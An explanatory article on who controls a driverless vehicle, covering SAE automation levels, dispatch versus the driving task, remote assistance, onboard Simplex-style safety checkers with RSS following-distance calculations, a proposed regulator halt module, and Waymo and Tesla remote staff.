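# Who controls an autonomous vehicle: driving software, fleet dispatch and external oversight

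## The parties, their powers and the four questions

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, in at least some places and conditions, with nobody at the wheel. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app, but similar technology also moves parcels, freight and shuttle passengers. Engineers call the equipment that does the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, an engineering standards body, gives the standard definition in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. J3016 defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and it sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person. A Level 4 system never has to, but it works only under defined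 conditions, and a Level 5 system works wherever a typically skilled person could drive. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are Level 4.

A human taxi driver accepts the fare, picks the route, steers, follows police orders at a closed road and pays any fines. Without a driver, the automated driving system (ADS) takes over only some of these jobs. Others go to the company that assigns trips, staff in a remote control room or the manufacturer's legal department. Increasingly, there is also an oversight layer, meaning a party or device that is separate from the driving software and the dispatcher and has a defined power over what they do.

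SAE International wrote its taxonomy of driving automation for experts, but the media and the public now discuss the subject too (Kim, 2026). A revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September with reworded one-line descriptions of the levels. The 2021 wording still matters because the California Department of Motor Vehicles' autonomous vehicle rulebook, *Order to Adopt*, refers to that edition by date.

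### One trip, from booking to drop-off

Suppose a passenger books a ride across a city at six in the evening. She summons the car and enters a destination, and there her part ends: under California's definition a passenger does not engage the technology, monitor the vehicle or operate it. Software at the fleet's operator then picks a car and sends it to her. This is dispatch in the ordinary sense of the taxi trade, the assigning of trips, destinations, waiting places and service stops to the vehicles of a fleet. (SAE International gives the word a narrower meaning, placing a vehicle into driverless service by engaging its ADS, but acknowledges the ordinary one.)

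The ADS drives the car from the moment it pulls out, without any involvement from the dispatcher. It selects the lane and speed, brakes for a pedestrian, and either overtakes a cyclist or waits behind.

Halfway through the trip, the car reaches roadworks that are not on its map and stops, because the ADS cannot find a way through. The ADS sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and sends back a path around the roadworks. The ADS then drives that path itself.

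Public authorities do most of their work before the trip and may never appear during it. They decide whether a company may run cars without drivers, and on what evidence. One common form of evidence is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Governments also set minimum performance standards. A Chinese standard due to take effect on 1 July 2027 requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports formal approval of the first global technical regulation on such systems. Police and fire services impose more immediate limits when they close a street.

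Even a drop-off involves decisions by several parties. The passenger gives dispatch the address, the ADS finds a gap at the kerb, and the city has already banned stopping in the bus lane.

### Why choosing the trip is not part of driving it

SAE International calls the real-time part of this work the dynamic driving task. It consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals to make the vehicle noticeable. It excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints.

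The exclusion rests on a division of driving that J. A. Michon proposed in 1985. Operational effort is the split-second correction of steering and speed. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, including deciding whether to overtake, when to change lane and how fast to go. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. The dynamic driving task covers only operational and tactical effort. SAE International treats strategic choices as the user's to make, and automating them does not change this. In a ride-hailing fleet, software may set the timing, the route and even the destination, but it does so for purposes the dispatcher has defined, so these choices remain outside the driving task.

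This division between driving and choosing trips is the most useful one in the taxonomy for working out who controls the vehicle, because one company can supply the driving and another the trips. The dispatcher only has to give the ADS a place and perhaps a time. The dispatcher doesn't need to know how the car will get through a junction, and the ADS doesn't need data on why the trip exists. A dispatcher can therefore have complete authority over where a car goes without having any over whether it brakes.

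The division is less clear for route selection. SAE International lists it among the functions of fleet operations. But Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, place route planning in the planning stage of the driving software, before setting it aside as outside their subject. They also note that the industry association 5GAA says a remote operator may choose a new route. SAE International classifies the activity regardless of the person's job title. One employee may both advise stuck cars and send cars to new destinations, but the second activity is dispatch, not remote assistance.

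The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed an automated driving system (ADS) to work, such as places, road types, weather, hours and traffic. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle confined to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An ADS cannot properly carry out an order to go to an address outside its domain, whatever the dispatcher's authority. Because the domain is a design limit, not a permit, a regulator may allow the ADS to operate in only some of the conditions it was designed for.

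The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that the ADS brings the vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach it without human help. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane, depending on the failure and the surroundings. "Risk" here means the risk of a crash, so a car can meet the definition while stopped in front of a fire station. Stationary robotaxis do obstruct people. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report from San Francisco's transportation authority, records a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

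### Remote staff, and where their input enters the car

People can be involved with a vehicle remotely in four ways. Remote monitoring means receiving and assessing data on the car's position, state and surroundings. Remote assistance means giving information, advice or permission while the ADS keeps driving. Remote driving means performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, and the remote driver may overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Remote intervention, a category that Shi and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Wolf and others, falls between assistance and driving. The remote person overrides the ADS without steering, by releasing a vehicle to start or continue, ordering a safe stop, or deactivating the vehicle.

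These labels are hard to apply because the same action in a control room can fit more than one of them. Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes, universities and industry, propose a test based on which stage of the vehicle's driving software processes the human's input. The software has three stages. In the sense stage, it takes in camera, lidar and other sensor data, locates the car, identifies surrounding objects and predicts where they will go. In the plan stage, it selects a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path. In the act stage, a controller turns the plan into movements of the steering, throttle and brake. The human is assisting if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input goes to the controllers or actuators in the act stage.

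Their example is a remote operator who sits at a steering wheel with pedals. The car has stopped for something ahead, perhaps a shadow, and needs confirmation that it can drive over it. The operator keeps the wheel straight and presses the accelerator. If the vehicle converts those movements into steering and throttle, this is remote driving. If the vehicle only interprets them as confirmation that the way is clear, then plans and drives for itself, this is assistance, even though the operator used a wheel and pedals.

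The test is useful because it bases the label on whether the vehicle can still check what the human has sent. When input arrives at the plan stage, the driving software can still verify it, replan or override it. Germany's technical supervisor counts as an assistant under this test because the law requires the vehicle to verify any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes. However, the test makes the distinction between driving and assisting depend on the software's architecture, which neither a police officer at the roadside nor a visitor to the control room can see. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account or demand its documents.

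Input is harder to classify when the assistant and the car disagree about an object. SAE International describes an ADS that stops for something apparently too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. SAE International classes this as ordinary remote assistance. Shi and colleagues agree with that label, but warn that such input may lead the software to ignore an object it had detected. They then treat the car as outside its design domain, where its own collision avoidance is unreliable, and require continuous human monitoring until it is through. Within the domain, an assistant may approve a manoeuvre and stop watching. So input classed as advice because of where it enters the system can still determine what the car does, and can do so by removing the software's own check, which was the reason for classing it as advice.

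The other unresolved problem is how to classify intervention. Shi and colleagues report it as a separate category, but their definition of assistance includes a remote assistant who deactivates a defective vehicle. California also extends the assistant's role to alerting the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The scheme separates informing the car from steering it, and a stop order does neither, so it has no clear place there. The scheme also doesn't cover dispatch, which Shi and colleagues leave out of scope. Questions of authority, as opposed to software design, require a different scale.

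### Five grades of power

The scale below ranks powers by how much freedom they leave the recipient of an instruction, regardless of who sends it or how firmly it is worded.

| Grade | What the holder can do | What remains open to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Receive data from the vehicle, or watch it | Everything |
| Advise | Supply information or propose an action | To check the proposal and reject it |
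| Restrict | Take options away: a street, an hour, a speed | To choose freely among the rest |
| Stop | Halt the vehicle, or keep it from moving off | To choose how and where to halt safely |
| Command | Require a particular action | Only the details of carrying it out |

Each power applies only to a particular kind of decision. A dispatcher commands destinations but does not even advise on manoeuvres. A higher grade of power also does not always include the lower ones. SAE International mentions driverless vehicles in which a passenger can pull an emergency lever. That passenger can stop the car but cannot suggest a better lane.

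In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi has stopped at a fire hose lying across a street. The dispatcher wants it to continue to the booked address because another customer is waiting for the car. A remote assistant, who can see the end of the hose on the camera feed, wants it to go around on the far side of the road. A firefighter standing beside the car wants it to back out of the street at once.

The dispatcher holds the highest grade, but it doesn't help here because the command concerns the destination, which the car already has. Dealing with the obstacle is part of the driving task. The most the dispatcher can do is change the trip, by cancelling it or naming an address behind the car, and hope that the ADS finds a way to turn.

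The remote assistant's proposed path is advice. Cars at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can reject suggestions from remote personnel, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If the ADS calculates that the far lane is unsafe, the car stays where it is. If the assistant mistakenly reports that the hose is only a painted line, that report is also advice, but it removes the car's reason for stopping, and the car may drive over the hose.

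Of the three, the firefighter probably has the strongest claim to be obeyed but the weakest means of instructing the car. SAE International considers a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, and concludes that the officer is not a remote driver but only creates conditions that the ADS may sense. A firefighter's shout or wave has the same status. The software may act on the signal if it recognises it, but otherwise nothing happens. Standing in front of the car gives the firefighter a crude stop power, but in this situation the car needs to move. Remote staff may be of little help. Waymo's assistants respond when the driving system requests guidance, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points to a shooting incident as showing the limits of that arrangement when the public needs urgent intervention. The remaining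 option is to get in and drive. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* counts at least six emergencies in which first responders drove Waymo cars or otherwise took control of them. A firefighter who drives the car manually has full command of it, with the ADS no longer involved.

Final control is the power to decide when two instructions conflict. In the hose example, the ADS can keep the car still whatever the dispatcher or the assistant instructs, and nobody at a distance can overrule it to make the car move unless the company has fitted the car for remote driving. Designers can grant the power to stop a car fairly freely, because several parties can hold it without contradicting each other. Fewer parties hold the power to make a car move, though emergencies often call for it, because it has to be reconciled with every reason the car had for stopping.

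### Control and accountability

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" without qualification. Engineers, lawyers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it, and saying that a driver lacks control may wrongly suggest that all human authority has gone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company post on remote assistance, uses the word without qualification in its title. The phrase fits staff who send no steering commands, but it leaves open how often their advice determines what the car does next.

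Operational control is the ability to change what a vehicle does, and accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its legal or financial consequences. A human driver usually has both, but in a driverless fleet they may fall to different companies. SAE International's list of fleet functions suggests this split, since it places acting as the responsible agent towards police and emergency services under fleet operations, while the ADS does the driving.

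If the remote assistant in the hose example reports a painted line, the car drives across, the hose bursts and the water fails. Both the assistant's answer and the software that accepted it changed the car's behaviour. The assistant may not work for the manufacturer. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, addresses its guidance on training remote assistants to ADS developers, fleet operators and other organisations involved in the work, any of which might employ the assistant. Yet if this happens in California and a police officer alleges a traffic violation, the officer's notice of noncompliance goes to the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer made no decision that evening.

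There is a fair argument for placing the duty on the manufacturer, which built the channel that carried the mistaken answer and decided how much the car would check before acting on it. A contractor's employee who sees a few seconds of video is poorly placed to answer for that design. But a party that is accountable for an outcome also has to be able to explain it, and other organisations may hold the evidence. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of governance in transport systems that several organisations run together, describes a cloud operator's update to a software model that changes how roadside equipment behaves and creates a risk in the vehicle. Three organisations then each hold part of the trail, and none has all of it. The paper treats the mismatch between legal responsibility, operational control and the location of the computing as a distinct problem, one that a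 framework written for a single company handles badly.

### Four questions for any overseer

An overseer of a driverless vehicle may be a circuit under the bonnet, a control room, a fire department or a ministry. Four questions make their powers easier to compare than job titles or the word "oversight" do.

1. What can the overseer tell the vehicle? The answer needs both a grade and a subject, since command over destinations and command over braking have little in common.
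2. Through what channel does the instruction travel? It may go straight into the driving software, or by way of remote staff, or by telephone to the manufacturer. A channel that opens only when the car asks for help is of no use to someone who needs the car to move, and one that depends on a mobile network fails with the network.
3. Whose decision stands in a conflict? Stopping and moving often need separate answers, as they did at the hose.
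4. Who answers for the outcome? That party may not be the one that gave the instruction, and it may not hold the records that would explain what happened.

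## An independent checker inside the vehicle

An independent checker is a second program, or a separate computer, inside the car. It compares what the driving software is about to do with a set of safety limits and blocks anything outside them. Because it needs no mobile network and can react within a fraction of a second, it can intervene in manoeuvres that are over before anyone in a control room could respond.

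Makers add such checkers because they cannot prove in advance that the driving software is safe. Much of this software now consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than rules an engineer could read. Road testing cannot practically provide the proof either. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the rate of fatal accidents under human drivers at one per million hours. A car averaging 30 miles an hour would have to cover 30 million miles to support a claim that it matched this rate. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and supporting that claim would take 30 billion miles. The count would start again after any change to the planning software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation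 Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, argues more broadly that neither architecture, testing nor formal verification can guarantee on its own that a machine will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The agenda therefore adds a checker that works while the machine runs.

### Simplex: a simple program guarding a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the standard design, called Simplex, in a 2001 paper. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and a short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast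 program misses its deadline or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if the fast sorter were a person. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list because no quick test shows whether it is the right command. Sha settles for a weaker test of whether the system could still be recovered after carrying out the command. Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

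1. The high-performance controller, here the learned driving software, proposes an action, such as holding its speed behind a lorry.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the car would then be in, and tests whether the safe controller could still keep it out of danger from there.
3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out, even if it is a clumsy one.
4. If the proposal fails, the monitor rejects it and gives control to the safe controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.

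Most of the design effort goes into the second step. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper of the same name, explains that the monitor cannot wait until the system reaches a safety limit, just as a driver cannot avoid a wall by braking immediately in front of it. The monitor has to switch earlier, at the edge of the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the safe controller can regain control without crossing a limit. Sha calculates this region with a Lyapunov function, a measure that falls as a system settles, and looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. The calculation suits machines that engineers can approximate with linear equations. Without a precise model, they may have to find the region by experiment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep learning, adds that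 engineers have to devise a new switching rule for each use.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws with more than 25 years of service on the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. If the monitor switches to the secondary controller, the aircraft keeps flying. In a car, the safe controller often only brakes, and several objections to checkers come from this difference.

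On the scale of powers, a Simplex monitor can restrict the driving software, and its safe controller can command the brakes. When the monitor and the driving software conflict, the monitor's decision prevails, but only on matters its designers included. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters concentrate on collisions, drivable areas and local manoeuvres. They may approve a smooth turn that takes the car into a restricted area or leaves it unable to finish its trip. Such a filter would not account for a street that the fire service has closed unless somebody added the closure to its limits. If the same company writes the planner and the monitor, it is accountable for both, and no outsider gains any power even though the monitor is technically separate.

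### A following distance as a safety limit

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that the monitor can use as its test in road traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper that adapts RSS to driver assistance, describes the original role of RSS as a "safety seal" on the decisions of self-driving cars.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot ensure that none of them hits it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and turn the legal duty of care into five rules. The car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

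The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Two cars are travelling in one lane when the front car brakes hard. The rear car needs a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still speeding up during that moment. It then brakes more gently than the car in front. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
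- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car may apply once it has responded.
- b_max is the strongest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

If the sum comes out negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

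RSS calls a shorter gap dangerous and requires a "proper response" to it. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not set off while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front. The car sets off with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response, which ends with a safe gap or a standstill. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur for motion along the lane. In Simplex terms, the formula defines the edge of the recovery region and the proper response is the safe controller.

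### The power to choose the numbers

If the maker of the rear car decides that its brakes are good enough to set b_min at 6 m/s², the braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap shrinks by almost half, to about 24 metres. The other parameters also affect the gap.

| Change from the first example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| b_min of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| b_max of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
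| ρ of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m |

These choices affect everyone on the road. If cars are five metres long and drive at the minimum gap, a lane at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the 43-metre gap and 2,500 with the 24-metre gap. A city short of road space and a company that wants quick trips would both have reason to prefer the shorter gap, but it can lead to a crash if the assumption behind it fails. For example, if a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², a car keeping a 24-metre gap would in the worst case hit the front car at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h, even though the monitor would have approved its position until the front car braked.

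Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high b_max makes the model's assumptions safer, but at the extreme the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for robots and humans, and for ice, snow and wet roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

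Whoever sets the parameters therefore largely controls what the checker allows. If the maker sets them, the checker enforces the maker's view of acceptable risk. A regulator that set them would restrict the manoeuvres of every car at all times, without a communication link to any of them.

### What independence is worth

A checker is valuable only if it works when the planner fails. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses 1% of these mistakes. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets through once in a million hours.

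Now suppose that 10% of the planner's mistakes have a cause that also disables the checker, such as low sun dazzling a camera that both rely on. All of these mistakes get through, along with 1% of the others:

10⁻⁴ × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

This is once in about 92,000 hours, eleven times as often as before. Improving the checker would barely lower the rate, which would still be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ if the checker missed only 0.1% of the other mistakes. Halving the share of common causes would nearly halve the rate. An estimate of that share is therefore more important for a maker to publish than its checker's miss rate.

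That number is hard to obtain. Foo's slides record Sha's objection that, even when separate teams write separate programs, no method can assure that their faults are independent, and no reliable method measures the effect if they are not. Writing separate versions also divides the development effort. Sha uses a simple model in which reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is complexity and E is development effort. With C = 1 and E = 5, a single program has a reliability of 0.82. Three programs that vote, each with a third of the effort, reach only 0.57 together, even if their faults are independent. Sha therefore relies on a simple core rather than on variety for its own sake.

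*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, identifies which information a checker may safely share with the software it checks. The paper represents the driving software as a network, with arrows from each function to the functions that depend on it. The checker guards the obstacle detector. It must not use the output of anything upstream of that detector, because a single upstream fault could then corrupt both. It may use functions on a separate branch, such as lane detection.

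The rule is useful, but it uses "independent" in a narrow sense, meaning only that neither function uses the other's output. The paper's standard example is lane detection and obstacle detection, which share sensor inputs, so mud on one sensor could make both fail. The proof still holds because it covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, and because Bansal and colleagues separately assume that the sensors work correctly. Many of the shared causes in the arithmetic above would fall outside those conditions.

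### Checkers in current driving systems

Several companies now put checks around learned driving software, some more separate from that software than others. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), by General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes the company's guardrails, which test each planned trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal presents this as one integrated design in which the trajectory generator and the guardrails can both use the same perception outputs, such as tracked objects and maps. The guardrails can catch a path that leaves the road or takes a bend too fast, but if perception has missed a pedestrian, they may well approve a path that would hit them. Bansal and colleagues prohibit this kind of upstream sharing in a checker that has to guarantee safety.

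NVIDIA describes more separation. Its main driving model is end-to-end, meaning that one learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions, and a "diverse modular stack" supports the checks on it. Software built on a different principle is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, though how much less again depends on the causes of error they share. PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, combines a learned driving model with a "Safety Assurance Model" and a redundant fallback system, and remote staff provide a further check. Its lorries carry paid freight in Texas with a safety driver on board, who can still correct what the automatic layers miss.

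Separate programs may also run on the same hardware. *Architecting Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), an engineering paper on brakes, warns that moving brake functions onto central computers that also run AI workloads makes it harder to show that the brakes are isolated and will keep working after a fault.

Published rates of false and missed interventions are scarce, and Agarwal gives none for General Motors. Bansal and colleagues report some from tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their checker uses a conventional geometric algorithm on data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. They can prove that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. To imitate a failure of the driving software, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle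 present. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs ending in a collision | Harmless obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the original checker | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a checker that also uses lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither checker missed an obstacle that mattered, but ten runs are few. A checker that missed one obstacle in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of a clean record, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. More strikingly, the original checker ended nine runs out of ten because of an obstacle that the car would have passed safely. Lane data reduced this to three runs, and Bansal and colleagues attribute those three to obstacles that seemed to encroach slightly on the car's lane. Even the successful runs took about 15 seconds,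 compared with 10.5 for the unchecked software. All of this concerns stationary obstacles, with working sensors and brakes, so the figures are weak evidence of how the checkers would perform at a busy junction.

### Bad measurements, needless braking and dangerous stops

Even flawless RSS rules can fail if the car measures the gap wrongly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish between errors in a car's decisions and errors in its equipment, and the rules address only the decisions. For sensing, they propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect any one object. If failures were independent, two subsystems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But if just 1% of their failures had a common cause, the joint rate would be more than 300 times higher. This approach is sound in principle, but it needs evidence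 of independence that is very hard to collect.

Critics also object that cautious software brakes unnecessarily. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator describes self-driving software that brakes suddenly for what may be only a shadow. There the driving software causes the braking, and a checker with a veto adds a second source of it. Bansal and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a graded response, in which the checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. In the other, the checker returns the limit that the proposal broke, the planner submits a new proposal, and the checker brakes only if this one fails too. With this second method, 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in the car's lane reached their destination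 in a different simulator, nuPlan. The method worked when the planner happened to start changing lane before the car entered the braking zone, so it depends on a responsive planner. It does not reduce safety, because the checker tests the second proposal as strictly as the first.

Dangerous stops are a more serious problem. The safety proof for a Simplex system requires that some safe action always be available, and Bansal and colleagues use controlled braking as that action. But a car that brakes to a halt on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend can avoid one collision and still risk another. RSS deals with following traffic by making each driver responsible for the gap ahead. The RSS paper also considers requiring a front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but rejects this because the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. Leaving out that requirement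 keeps the rules consistent and makes clear who is at fault in a rear-end crash, but such crashes can still happen.

The obvious improvement is a safe controller that can drive to the shoulder, which would be closer to what the Boeing 777 has. It would have to find the lane, judge the traffic and plan a path, and each addition makes it harder to verify. Designers therefore choose between a simple fallback that may stop the car in a bad place and a more capable one that they can't fully verify. The choice matters more in a large fleet, where one shared fault could stop many cars at once.

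### A retrofit device that can halt but not steer

In the designs above, the maker usually controls the checker. One proposal would give a public authority the power to stop the vehicle. *From Specification to Silicon* (Reichwein, 2026), a self-published article, describes a "Sovereign Interrupt Module", a hardware unit that acts on halt signals carrying the authority's cryptographic signature. David Reichwein runs a Nashville company that, according to Autonomous Intelligence's *How Deterministic Control Systems May Redefine Computing and Autonomous AI* (2026), designs architectures and does not sell products. The company had filed eight provisional patent applications by May 2026.

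In existing vehicles, the module would be retrofitted to the CAN bus, the shared wiring through which a car's electronic units exchange messages. It could not steer, because it could not rewrite the driving software's commands from there. It could force the network into an error state called bus-off, which Reichwein expects to trigger the manufacturer's built-in failsafe. He adds two further layers, one a relay that cuts power and the other control over the brakes. New vehicles would carry a fuller version that could intercept commands. Reichwein says the retrofit has 80% of the fuller version's capability, but doesn't show how he got this figure.

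The module reacts to halt orders and to signs of radio interference or false position data. It is not a Simplex monitor, because it doesn't test whether the car can stop safely from its present state. A halt order could arrive while the car is overtaking on a bend, for example. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify whenever a simple component guards a complex one, and they are still a fair test of the retrofit.

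Protection means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. The module is well protected because it has separate hardware and keys. The maker's failsafe may not be, since it could share sensors, code or a computer with the faulty software. If the failsafe also has to send its brake commands over the CAN bus, the module will have disabled the network the failsafe needs.

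Timeliness means acting within a deadline. Reichwein sets a target of 200 milliseconds between a valid signal and the start of a controlled deceleration. A car at 20 m/s travels four metres in that time, but where it stops depends on the failsafe.

Fault tolerance means that the simple component works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for, but a single cause can still affect both the driving software and the failsafe. If the failsafe normally fails once in 1,000 uses, but the fault that prompts the authority to act has also disabled it in one case out of ten, about one halt in ten will fail. An authority would most want the power to halt vehicles when the maker's software was malfunctioning, and it would then have little reason to rely on a failsafe from the same maker.

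Reichwein's best answer is the other two layers, because a module that could control the brakes itself would not need the failsafe. But he also writes that existing vehicles do not allow integration with their control units unless the maker rewrites the firmware, and the article does not explain how the module would otherwise control the brakes. Cutting the power is risky in a car with electric brakes. The brake design in *Architecting Safety-Critical Systems* has dual controllers and redundant power supplies. Reichwein plans closed-course tests of stability after a power cut at speeds from 15 to 75 mph, as part of a 360-day programme with strict pass criteria. The article reports no results from the programme.

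The module could also halt cars that nobody intended to stop. It treats radio jamming as an attack and slows the car, so someone with a powerful jammer could slow every equipped car within range. It also slows a car that has received no valid signal for 180 seconds. Reichwein extends this limit to 300 seconds in known tunnels but also says the 180-second rule applies everywhere. Under either limit, a long enough queue in a tunnel could cause the module to stop cars there.

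A power to stop that relies on the maker's failsafe is therefore only as safe as that failsafe. To find out how safe it is, an authority would have to test each vehicle model at road speed, with the network down and the driving software at fault. It would probably need the maker's documents and help, which the retrofit was supposed to make unnecessary. A gentler design would first send the ADS an authenticated request to reach a minimal risk condition and use bus-off only if the car did not comply, but the maker would have to build in a way to receive the request. Responsibility for a crash would also be unclear. Reichwein gives the authority a tamper-proof record of each halt, which would help to explain what happened. But if another vehicle struck the halted car, the authority that ordered the stop, the installer of the module and the maker of the failsafe could each have grounds to blame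 the others.

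## Remote staff at Waymo and Tesla

An onboard checker can stop a car from doing something dangerous, but it cannot interpret a confusing scene, so robotaxi companies employ people to do that. At Waymo, remote assistants answer queries from the ADS and suggest paths while the ADS does the driving. Tesla's remote operators do similar work, but as a last resort they may also drive the car at up to 10 mph.

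Much of what the public knows about the two designs comes from a dispute in the US Congress. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. His letter to Waymo complained that the industry had published little about these workers, including whether they were in the United States (Markey, 2026). A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) describes alarm in both parties, and Carter (2026), a House Republican, asked the transport secretary to investigate. Miller (2026), a newsletter writer, disliked the "gotcha" mood and wanted people to discuss human help for automated vehicles as normal.

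All seven companies replied, and Tesla's answer was unusual. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the more usual position, which is that people can send suggestions to Aurora's driverless lorries but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them remotely.

### A request for help at Waymo

According to Waymo's letter, signed by its head of operations on 17 February, the car's automated driving system (ADS) contacts an assistant in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if it could confidently carry on without it. Assistants don't monitor the cars for problems. The system matches each request with a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.

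Waymo says little in its letter about what the assistant sees. Some requests are to check whether the cabin is empty or clean, which requires a view of the inside, and others are for a path around an obstacle, which requires a view of the street. Zoox, another robotaxi company, states more explicitly in its own reply that its staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and that they also see the action the ADS intends to take.

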